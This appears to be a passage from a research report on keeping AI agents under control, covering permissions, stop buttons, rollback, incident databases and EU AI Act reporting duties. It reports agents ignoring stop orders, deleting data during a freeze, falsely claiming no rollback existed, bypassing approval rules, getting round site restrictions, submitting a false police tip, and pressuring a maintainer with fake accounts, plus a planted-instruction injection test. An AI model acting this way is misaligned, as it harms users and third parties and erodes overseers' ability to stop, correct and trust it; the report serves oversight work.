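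The permissions have to come from the settings, because a permission that the agent never uses does not appear in the log. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Ajar* that security researchers have long compared granted and used permissions in phone apps and cloud accounts. They also show that a list of tools is too coarse, with a test case in which the same payment tool can update a tenant's rent or redirect another payment to an attacker. The shop therefore needs to record amounts, recipients and order numbers as well as tool names.

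Users can also permit more than they realise. Anthropic reports that many Claude Code users have let the agent run any Python program without asking. This rule permits almost anything, even though it covers only one programming language, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere.

An unused permission may still be necessary for a rare job. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests which permissions a coding agent needs for a task by removing one at a time and running the task again. If the result still passes its tests, the task did not need that permission. The shop could do the same with past requests, including unusual ones, in a copy of its systems. However, there may be no single correct set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found several minimal sets that allowed different operations for about 30% of tasks in Microsoft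 Graph, the interface to Microsoft's online services.

How long an agent holds a permission also matters. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts the permissions an agent holds but does not need at each step. Suppose the refund agent looks up an order, pays the refund and emails the customer, and each step requires one permission.

- If it holds all three permissions throughout, it has two unnecessary ones at each step, for a total of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.
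- If it receives each permission when needed but keeps it afterwards, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.
- If each permission expires after its step, the total is 0.

Yu and colleagues also tried this with a small model that handled simulated email. After sending an approved message, the model received a planted instruction to send another to an outsider. The second message went out in all nine runs where the model still had permission to send, and in none of the three where the permission had expired. The researchers had specified in advance which permission each step needed. A general-purpose agent's steps are harder to predict, but a shop whose refunds nearly all follow the same three steps could set similar limits.

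## Can agents be stopped and their actions undone?

Narrower permissions reduce the damage an agent can do, but it will still take some wrong actions, and the company then has to stop it and repair what it did. Developers document a way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to do so for four that can run by themselves: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n, a tool for automating office work. Some business platforms only let a customer stop every agent at once or withdraw the agent from use. Two browser agents, Comet and Browser Use, gave users no easy way to step in before a task had finished.

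### When an agent ignores the order to stop

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. She had tried the same set-up on a smaller inbox for weeks, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). She told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing "until I tell you to", but it started deleting anyway. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post reproduced in ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails*, so she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent.

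The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that Yue repeatedly told the agent to stop, then terminated it from the Mac mini. She thought the agent had lost her instruction during compaction, when a harness replaces a long conversation with a summary to fit within the model's limits. Accounts of the damage differ. The database describes an attempt to delete emails, while the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds were deleted. Yue's post supports the claim that emails were deleted but gives no number.

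Her phone commands probably failed because they were messages to the model, which could carry on regardless. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, measured the difference between asking an agent to stop and forcing it to. In 40 runs, agents using two older OpenAI models received an order to halt while checking a server's health. None stopped, and they ran about 2.5 more commands on average. In half of these runs, the order came as a message in the conversation, and all 20 agents acknowledged it but finished the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs of the same task.

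In a further test with six models, the harness ended the run as soon as the order to stop appeared. This worked in all 120 runs, whereas agents that were free to decide stopped in only 28 of 120 (23%). Five of the six models, including the much newer Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in at most five of their 20 runs. The harness result mainly confirms that the code worked, since the decision wasn't left to the model. The 23% may also understate how often agents would obey their users. The order arrived in a tool's output, where attackers hide malicious instructions, so an agent has good reason to distrust it.

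A harness can also report a stop that hasn't happened. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) tested Crewroom, a desktop harness of Joshi's own. When the user interrupted a 30-second command in one of Crewroom's modes, the harness immediately reported it as "aborted before completion", but in all three trials the command kept running and took effect. For a true stop, Joshi requires that no further tool starts, the harness sends the model no new request, helper agents stop too, and open approval requests disappear. If a request stayed open, a clerk who clicked "allow" could trigger a payment after the agent had supposedly stopped.

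Agents are harder to stop when several organisations run parts of the same system. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) notes that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and they found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 retained for analysis, though some reports may have omitted a stop that occurred. In incidents involving agents where a stop had been possible, the missing element was usually the technical means rather than the legal authority.

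### The Replit deletion

Stopping an agent is of little use once it has deleted a database. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. SaaStr reports that the agent kept changing code during a freeze, despite eleven warnings in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands that deleted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. The app used one database for both development and live data.

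The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that no rollback existed. Lemkin repeated this in public, and Analytics India Magazine quoted him as saying "No ability to rollback". But The Stack noted that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. Lemkin tried it against the agent's advice and got his data back, according to the blogger Vanlightly.

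An agent's claim about whether an action can be undone is therefore poor evidence. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on recovery, and that Replit has since given it that access. Replit also separated development databases from live ones and added a one-click restore. However, SaaStr considered a true code freeze impossible to enforce. The rollback that recovered Lemkin's data also discarded every change since the chosen checkpoint, including the user's own edits.

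### Four ways to undo an action

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, distinguishes three kinds of rollback: restoring an agent's stored information, reversing a half-finished task, and undoing an effect outside the system, such as a payment. It calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds that undoing outside effects is rarer still. A vendor whose product restores only stored information could truthfully advertise rollback, so a customer needs to ask what the product restores.

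The harness can copy the files or database before the agent acts (a snapshot) and restore that copy if something goes wrong. This is fairly quick. *DeltaBox* (2026) measured 0.8 and 1.1 seconds to save a snapshot in two existing sandboxes, and about half a second to restore one. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reports a delay of 1.8 seconds, or 14.5%, per operation. But restoring a snapshot can't recall a sent email, and it can erase work that people have done since the snapshot was taken.

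Staging delays an action instead of reversing it. For example, the harness puts an email in a queue, a person or program checks it, and the harness then sends or deletes it. *Cordon* (2026), a design for agents that use tools, holds all outside effects this way, because after release the system can only record them or compensate for them. Staging fails when the harness doesn't detect that an action is irreversible. It also works badly for some jobs, because an agent that needs a supplier's reply can't continue while its question sits in a queue.

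*Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a transaction as a group of related actions that takes final effect only if it meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back the group's effects or compensates for them. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The harness lets the bookings go ahead but holds the email. If the flight booking fails, the harness cancels the other bookings in reverse order and deletes the email. A transaction with two irreversible actions can still end half done, because the harness has to release one before the other, and the later one may fail.

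Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund, a cancellation or a correction. It often doesn't fully restore the original situation. A hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and a customer who receives a correction has already read the original message.

### What tests of rollback have found

Mohammadi and colleagues tested these methods on emails that should not have been sent. They interrupted an agent's task in five ways, such as a tool failure or a timeout, and ran 100 trials of each.

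| Method | Wrong emails that went out, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation afterwards | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Holding the email until the transaction is final | 0 |
| Holding, but with email wrongly classed as reversible | 300 |

These failure rates should not be expected in ordinary use. Compensation failed every time under four of the five interruptions and never under the other, so its 80% failure rate reflects the choice of interruptions. The comparison does show how much staging depends on classifying actions correctly. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, so holding all such actions might cause little delay if the harness can identify them.

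People find it hard to judge whether an agent's action can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools into five classes, ranging from no effect to irreversible effects. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools with an AI's help, only 75 ratings matched the draft list, and 67 put the tool in a less reversible class. Some of the disagreement was about whether to consider that outsiders might have seen a change before someone reversed it.

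Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens when someone else works on a file after the agent edits it. Restoring the whole file erased the later work in all eight cases. A more careful method compared both edits with the original. It removed only the agent's edit in the four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged for a person to resolve in the four where they overlapped. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created also erased a row someone had added later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so this rollback would have passed a test that checked only for the original state.

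Current models rarely repair their own mistakes fully. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) restarted 12 models from 129 points just after an agent had made an error. A full recovery meant fixing the error, leaving protected data intact and finishing the task. In tests with a simulated user, the agent also had to tell the user about the error. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of its runs unaided and 27% with a repair plan.

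Some of these errors had no possible fix. But in two of the three test environments, with a plan, even the best model fully recovered from only 54% of the errors known to be fixable. In the third, which simulates everyday apps, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error in place, sometimes including a duplicate payment. A high task-completion rate can therefore hide unrepaired damage.

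A stop order also has to arrive in time. Dokme and colleagues examined 30 recorded runs step by step and could establish exactly when nine errors became impossible to fix. Each became unfixable as soon as the agent took the wrong action, so a stop order one step later would have been too late.

### 200 records, 40 emails and three payments

Suppose a supplier recalls a kettle and an online shop's agent confuses two model numbers. It marks 200 orders as recalled, emails 40 customers telling them to stop using their kettles, and issues three refunds. A clerk notices and presses stop. When the shop starts correcting the errors an hour later, staff have edited 12 of the 200 records for other reasons, and 30 new orders have arrived.

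Restoring that morning's snapshot would correct all 200 records but erase the 12 edits and the 30 orders. The shop instead compares each record with its saved copy. Staff have not edited 188 of the records since, so software restores those exactly. In nine others, staff changed only the delivery address, so the software resets the recall mark and keeps the new address. In the last three, staff changed the recall mark itself, so a clerk settles those by hand.

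The shop can't recall any of the emails. It sends corrections to 39 customers and replaces the kettles that some have already thrown away. The remaining email gave a stranger another customer's home address, and a correction can't undo that. The shop cancels one payment that is still pending. One customer returns the money, and another has closed the account and doesn't reply.

| | Restored | Only compensated | Neither |
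|---|---|---|---|
| 200 records | 200 (3 of them by hand) | 0 | 0 |
| 40 emails | 0 | 39 | 1 |
| 3 payments | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Waghmare and Sufi's three conditions for exact restoration explain most of this pattern. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever makes the repair must be able to write that state back without outside help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. The records meet all three conditions if no customer or courier saw the recall mark, but delivered emails always fail the third condition.

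Staging would have helped more than any repair. If the shop had held the emails and payments until a clerk checked the batch, all 43 would still have been in the queue. But in a real recall, customers would have had to wait for a safety warning.

### What a test should report

Suppose also that six of the 40 emails and one of the three payments went out after the clerk pressed stop, because the agent had already passed them to other companies' systems. The last left 45 seconds after the order. A useful test would report four results:

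| Measure | Definition | Result at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | From the stop order to the last effect of the agent's work | 45 seconds |
| Actions after the order | Those that took effect after it, by type | 6 emails, 1 payment |
| Share of state restored | Items returned to their correct state, by type | 200 of 200 records, 0 of 40 emails, 1 of 3 payments |
| Later work lost | Legitimate changes that the repair erased | None, or 42 with the snapshot |

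The tester should time the last effect from outside records, such as those of the payment company. In Joshi's trials, the time on the screen would have been close to zero and the true time about 30 seconds. The tester should also report the share restored separately for each type of action. A single total for the shop would be 201 of 243, or 83%, which looks good even though no email was recalled.

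A stop button and a rollback feature need separate tests because either can work when the other fails. Yue's agent ignored her orders to stop, whether or not the emails could be recovered afterwards. Lemkin recovered data that a stop order could not have saved. Joshi recommends pressing the stop button at every stage of a task, including while a tool is running and while an approval request is open, and repeating some of these trials thirty times to catch timing faults. To test the rollback feature, the tester should have staff make legitimate changes after the agent's, then check that the rollback preserves them.

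The shop should also test stopping and rollback together, since each can interfere with the other. Stopping an agent halfway can leave an order marked as refunded when no money has moved. Restoring the records while the agent is still running can lead it to repeat the mistake. Similarly, in some of Mohammadi and colleagues' trials, a wrong email went out when the system restored a checkpoint and tried again. The tester should therefore stop the agent partway through a batch, confirm from outside records that nothing more is going out, and only then start the rollback.

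## What do incident reports and databases show?

Incident reports describe failures that tests of stopping and rollback miss because nobody anticipated them. The reports can prove that a kind of failure happens and sometimes explain why, but they are a poor guide to how often agents fail, because most depend on someone noticing the failure and making it public.

### How cases reach the databases

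The two best-known collections rely mainly on the press. Anyone can send a news article or other public report to the AI Incident Database, whose editors decide whether it describes a new incident or adds to an existing one. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to search the news and AI models to pick out articles about harm, group those on the same event and summarise them. A third collection, the AIAAIC repository, covers public controversies as well as harm.

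News stories about agents usually describe the damage but may not mention what access the agent had or who was supposed to be overseeing it. Incident databases rely on these stories, so they have the same gap. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that neither the AI Incident Database nor AIAAIC records an agent's autonomy level, the number of actions since the last human input, whether there was an approval checkpoint, or whether anyone could undo the result. Incident reports also mention an agent's permitted actions too inconsistently for researchers to classify their scope. The OECD's monitor has the same weakness because its summaries can contain no more about permissions or oversight than the articles do.

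### What went wrong in 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues tried to recover some of this information from the sources behind each entry. They started with the 3,754 records in AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database on 17 June 2026. They selected 979 by searching for 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and the words "agent" or "bot" in titles. Removing 29 duplicates and 255 records that did not fit their criteria left 695 incidents.

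The researchers checked 280 of the records the search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or one in four of those that qualified. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the omissions affect the counts more than the list of failure categories.

The researchers sorted the incidents into two bands of autonomy and 12 kinds of failure, and some incidents fit several kinds. In the low-autonomy band, a person took part in each of the agent's contributions. In the high-autonomy band, the agent led and people only delegated, approved or observed. Two researchers independently coded 139 incidents. Their agreement was almost perfect on autonomy (a kappa of 0.95) and good on the kinds of failure (0.74 to 0.93). The table shows six of the 12 kinds.

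| Kind of failure | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent went beyond what the user had delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| An error went unnoticed until it affected later actions or people | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| People saw the problem but had no time to prevent it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
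| Nobody could properly repair the result | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| Access or authority spread beyond its original purpose | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |

The autonomy bands differ most in time to intervene. This is partly a matter of definition, because a chatbot that only writes text seldom does anything a user could interrupt. But the difference also fits cases such as a Cursor agent that deleted a firm's live database and backups in about nine seconds. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the sizes of these counts. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are more recent, so differences between the bands may partly reflect newer products or changes in what journalists cover.

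The study also defines agents more broadly than most vendors would. Besides the incidents involving Lemkin's database and Yue's inbox, it includes chatbots that invented newspaper articles and a smart speaker that played loud music at 2 a.m. The high band is therefore more relevant to claims about autonomy, although it does not separate cases where the user approved the agent's plan from cases where the user saw only a summary afterwards.

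Individual cases can be more informative than the totals. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated permissions. According to Wang and colleagues, those permissions let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment, which took one of Amazon's cloud services in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. An auditor who read only the approval rule would have overestimated human control.

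### What users complain about

Most failures never make the news, but some users describe them online. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts by 82,951 people in eight Reddit communities from January 2025 to June 2026. They looked for cases where an agent handled a task in a way its user did not expect, and excluded general complaints and cases where the agent simply lacked the ability. They built a list of 23 kinds of failure by reading posts and reviewing further suggestions from an AI model. A classifier built on the same model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

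Of these failures, 498 (7.5%) were cases of "unsanctioned scope expansion", in which the agent did work outside the task. In another 276 (4.2%), the agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking. Only 81 (1.2%) were complaints that the agent had asked unnecessarily. People are less likely to post about a needless question than about a deleted file, so these counts don't show whether agents ask too little more often than they ask too much.

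The classifier probably missed many failures. Compared with human judgements on 95 posts, its labels had an average precision of 95% and an average recall of 66%, so it found about two-thirds of the failures the researchers had identified. The true recall may be even lower. The researchers chose 70 of the 95 posts because the classifier had already tagged them, and the other 25 were a random sample, in which failures would be rare. The test could therefore reveal little about failures that the classifier had overlooked completely.

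Both percentages are shares of the failures found, so they don't measure the risk of handing an agent a task. For example, 7.5% is a share of complaints, not the chance that an agent will exceed its task on a given job.

### Anthropic's disclosure and the false police tip

Companies can report incidents that neither journalists nor users have noticed. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of action that Claude had taken on real systems. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

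Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. It did not name the organisations and gave less detail about each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This limits how well outsiders can check its assessment.

One organisation identified itself. According to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages on 18 July. On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, the agent filled in a form indicating it might have information about a case. The police found the tip in the website's records. It had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

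The police first learned of the incident when Anthropic notified them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after the agent submitted the tip. Most of the delay seems to have come before Anthropic discovered the incident. Ava Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that discovery took more than two months. If so, Anthropic notified the police within about three weeks of finding out, and a legal deadline that started at discovery could have shortened only those weeks.

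The same article said nobody knew which model was involved, but the Associated Press named it the same day. A database entry based on only one of these stories could lack basic facts that were already public.

Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. It said it was changing its training, and it also cut live web access for internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The second change is easier to verify, because a tester can try to open a website from inside an evaluation.

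### What logs revealed about the AISI incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it had been running cybersecurity tests with open internet access and some safety filters off to find out what models can do. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in these tests took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempts failed, and Willison quotes AISI's statement that it knew of no real-world harm.

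The maintainer would have seen a bad contribution and some insistent strangers, but human attackers could equally have been responsible for both. AISI could establish much more from its own records. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that AISI discovered the problem through unusual data transfers, then found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, which involved models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the affected runs to Mythos 5, which was tested in 43 runs.

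The records also helped identify possible causes of the attack. AISI's technical report listed five factors that might have contributed. Out-Law, a legal news service, notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented the attack.

In October, AISI (2026) published results from replaying the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce how often it attacked, even though the model often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Ignorance about the target therefore seems an unlikely explanation for the attacks. Explicitly forbidding the attack might still have worked better than saying the target was real. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being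 tested, so they might behave differently when they believe an action is real.

Logs also changed the explanation for the four break-ins that Anthropic found in its own transcripts. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The owners of the affected systems could have discovered the break-ins, but their own records would not have shown what Claude had been told.

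### What a full incident report would contain

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that investigators consider three groups of causes. System factors concern how the developer trained and built the agent. Contextual factors concern what the agent encountered, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. Cognitive factors are errors in how it interpreted a request or chose its actions.

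To tell these apart, investigators need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and sometimes access to it, and information about its tools. Some of this is private, including users' prompts and browsing histories. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what a report should include from what companies should keep and give to investigators on request. The table applies their three kinds of information to the police tip.

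| Information | What the Associated Press reported | What an investigator would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | The date, the task in outline and the form submission | The exact instructions, the text of the tip, the steps before it, and whether anyone was watching |
| System | The model was Claude Haiku 4.5 | The harness, its settings and the safeguards in force |
| Tools | The agent could submit a form on a live website | Whether the browser tool could block a submission or ask for approval first |

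How to interpret the incident depends mostly on the agent's exact instructions. If the instructions were to prepare an example and stop before submitting anything, the agent exceeded its authorization, and the remedy would be better training or a technical block on submissions. If they were to carry out whatever task it had invented, submitting the form was arguably part of the job. In that case, the main mistake was running the job on live websites, and the remedy would be a different test.

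An incident report also needs the dates when the agent acted, when someone noticed, and when the company notified those affected. For the police tip, these dates would show how many of the 81 days passed before anyone noticed. The report should also state what limited the harm. In this case, it was apparently the website's handling of spam, which Anthropic did not control and could not rely on elsewhere.

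### Why counts are not rates

Incident databases can't show the rate at which agents fail, because they don't include the total number of opportunities for failure. Suppose one shop's refund agent handles ten million requests and exceeds its authorization in 0.1% of them, while another shop's agent handles 100,000 and does so in 1%. The first agent fails 10,000 times and the second 1,000 times. If the press reports one in every thousand failures, a database will list ten incidents for the first agent and one for the second, even though the second is ten times as likely to exceed its authorization on any given request. Incidents can also increase while agents improve, if use grows fast enough.

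An incident rate can also mislead if the total includes runs in which the incident could not have happened. Anthropic found four break-ins, fewer than one per 100 million transcripts searched, but only about 2% of those transcripts showed signs of internet access. In most of the rest, the agent probably had no opportunity to break into anything outside the test.

Some kinds of failure are also more likely to be publicized than others. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 frequent users of agents whether they had experienced each of five kinds of failure. How common a failure was on Reddit had almost no correlation with how many of these users had experienced it (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). For example, 13 of the 16 users asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, though it made up only 1.3% of the failures on Reddit. Only one of the 14 asked about exposure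 of private information had experienced it, though it made up 2.5%. These individual figures are rough because so few people were asked about each kind, and they show whether users had ever experienced a failure, not how often it occurs per task.

Duplicates, by contrast, inflate counts. Wang and colleagues compared 20 AIAAIC entries with 16 from the AI Incident Database, all with "agent" in the title, and found six events in both. At that rate, about 160 of all 979 records would be duplicates, but the researchers removed only 29. The small sample may exaggerate the overlap, but some events could still appear twice among the 695. The total also depends on the unit counted, since the AISI case can be counted as one incident, ten test runs or 19 actions.

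The same comparison gives a rough idea of how many events both databases miss. Together they held 30 different events. If each had found its cases independently, the total would be about 20 × 16 / 6, or 53, so 23 would be in neither. Because both databases depend on the press, they tend to find the same cases, so this method underestimates the total.

The method also can't account for harms that nobody notices or connects to an agent. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for weeks with no sign that an AI had written it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic began looking for break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had breached the AI company Hugging Face. One of the four break-ins dated from January but came to light in August. People in Mittal and colleagues' survey expected the failures they judged most serious to be the hardest to notice. Databases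 may therefore be least complete for the most serious failures.

### What incidents can establish

A single well-documented incident can disprove a claim that something cannot happen. After the Kiro outage, Amazon could not truthfully say that its two-person rule always stopped an agent from changing live systems. The number of failures investigators have confirmed is also a minimum for how many occurred. Incidents also provide realistic material for tests such as AuthorizationBench.

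An organisation that knows how many times it ran an agent can also use its incident records to calculate a rate. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, or 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%. If Anthropic and AISI counted in the same way, only one of the other 79 runs included such actions. These rates apply to two cybersecurity challenges with safeguards off, and they are weak evidence about an agent that answers customers.

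A shop can get a more relevant figure for its own refund agent by checking a random sample of requests, including those that nobody complained about. If staff examine 500 requests and find no unauthorised actions, the true rate is probably below 3/500, or 0.6%. Three divided by the sample size is a standard approximation for the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval when the sample contains no failures. This works only if staff would recognise an unauthorised action, so the shop should plant a few errors in the sample to test them.

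## What does the law require companies to report?

Most of the incident reports and usage figures outsiders have seen were published voluntarily or came out in investigations. Deception law penalises false claims about an agent, but it doesn't require a company to publish an automation rate. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 do impose reporting duties, though neither treats agents as a separate category. Whether the AI Act's strictest rules apply depends on what a system is for, and SB 53 applies to the developers of the largest models.

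### A hiring agent in Dublin

Suppose the online shop opens a warehouse in Dublin and buys an agent to screen job applicants. A small software company built the agent on another company's model. In one month, 2,000 people apply. The agent scores them all, recommends rejecting 1,700 and passes the other 300 to a recruiter. The agent's instructions require the recruiter to confirm each rejection before the agent emails the applicant. But the recruiter confirms them in batches of 100 and spends a minute on each batch, or 0.6 seconds per applicant.

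Annex III of the AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, along with credit scoring and law enforcement, according to the law firm Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The shop's refund agent does not fall under any of these uses, but it would come under the lighter transparency rules for systems that interact with people, which are described in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act. Customers would learn that they were dealing with an AI, but not whether a clerk approved its refunds.

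The Act's definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy", but autonomy does not determine which systems are high-risk. A program that ranks applications for a recruiter and an agent that rejects applicants by itself can both be high-risk, while a coding agent that works alone for days usually isn't.

A developer may argue that its system is not high-risk because it only does preparatory work for a human decision, which gives the developer a reason to emphasise the human's role. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so it would probably not cover an agent that scores applicants.

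A company might instead divide the work, with one agent collecting applications, another scoring them and a third sending the emails. According to Enzai, which sells software for AI governance, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat linked agents as a single high-risk system if they serve a high-risk purpose together. The law firm Gowling WLG notes in *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems under Article 6* (2026) that the guidelines are not binding. The target for a final version is the end of 2026, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

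The shop could also take on the developer's duties without writing any software. The amended Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, calls developers "providers" and treats a company as one if it changes the purpose of a general system so that the system becomes high-risk. If the shop told a general office agent to rank applicants, it would have to document, assess and register the resulting system. The original developer would normally have to supply documentation and technical access, but not if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. Companies that sell tools for building agents could put such a clause in their terms, leaving the shop with all the developer's duties.

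### When the European duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. The EU said the main reasons were delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

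Published start dates for incident reporting conflict. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an annotated copy of the provision, gives August 2026, while Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives December 2027 for Annex III systems. The later date is more convincing because no system falls under the incident article until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk apply. The amendments postponed those rules, though they did not change the incident article's own date. The same reasoning applies to registration.

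If a developer puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act will apply to it only after a significant change to its design. The European Union explains in the amendments that one unit sold before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. If the software company sold its first hiring agent in November 2027, it could keep selling the same design in 2029 without registering it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

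This exemption is hard to apply to agents because developers update them often. A new model, an extra tool or the removal of an approval step could each change how much the agent does alone, but the amendments don't specify whether any of these is a significant change of design. A developer has a reason to argue that these changes aren't significant, since it would then keep the exemption.

### What the public would see

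The hiring agent's developer will have to register it in an EU database before selling it. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires the entry to include the agent's purpose, a concise description of its data and operating logic, and its instructions for use. Under the Commission's *Article 71*, most of the database will be open to the public, but entries on law enforcement, migration and border control will not.

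The instructions are the most useful part of the entry. Under the rule reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, they must describe the human oversight measures and, where relevant, how customers can collect, store and interpret the logs. Anyone could therefore find out that a recruiter is supposed to confirm each rejection, which is more than most developers in the AI Agent Index disclosed. But the entry describes how the agent is meant to work, so it would be the same whether a company's recruiter reads every application or spends 0.6 seconds on each.

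The Dublin shop would not appear in the database. Among organisations that use high-risk systems, only public bodies and those acting for them must register, according to the European Commission's *Article 49*. A city council that bought the same agent would have to register its use. It would also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, describe how humans oversee the agent, send the results to a regulator and publish a summary. Private companies must make this assessment only in certain cases, such as when they provide public services or judge people's creditworthiness.

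A developer that claims the exemption for preparatory work must also register its system. Under the July amendments, the entry must still name the condition the developer relies on, but no longer has to summarise the developer's reasons. The developer must still document its assessment, which national authorities can request. A member of the public who doubted that a system only prepared human decisions would have much less information to check that claim.

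The shop must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system on the workers. Neither notice has to include how often a person changes the agent's recommendations.

### What would reach a regulator

The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The shop and the developer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Regulators can obtain records during an investigation, but neither company has to submit them routinely. The logs also may not show much about the recruiter. The Act requires logs for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, to identify the people who verified each result, but it has no equivalent rule for hiring.

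The Act requires human oversight to suit a system's risks and level of autonomy, but it does not define levels of autonomy or require anyone to measure them. Article 14 (as published by activeMind.legal) requires a system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can override or reverse an output, interrupt it with a stop button or similar control, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The shop must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Confirming rejections in batches may therefore break the law, but a regulator would have to investigate to find out.

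Reversing an output is also much narrower than rollback, because it may not undo the output's effects. A rejected applicant, for example, may already have accepted another job by the time the rejection is reversed. The developer does not have to publish how quickly the stop button works or what share of an agent's actions customers can undo.

An outside body would not normally check any of this before the agent went on sale. According to the amendments, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that involve outside assessors, so the developer of a hiring agent does its own assessment. The amendments mention "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes that defines which technologies an assessor is qualified to examine, and this mention creates no reporting duty.

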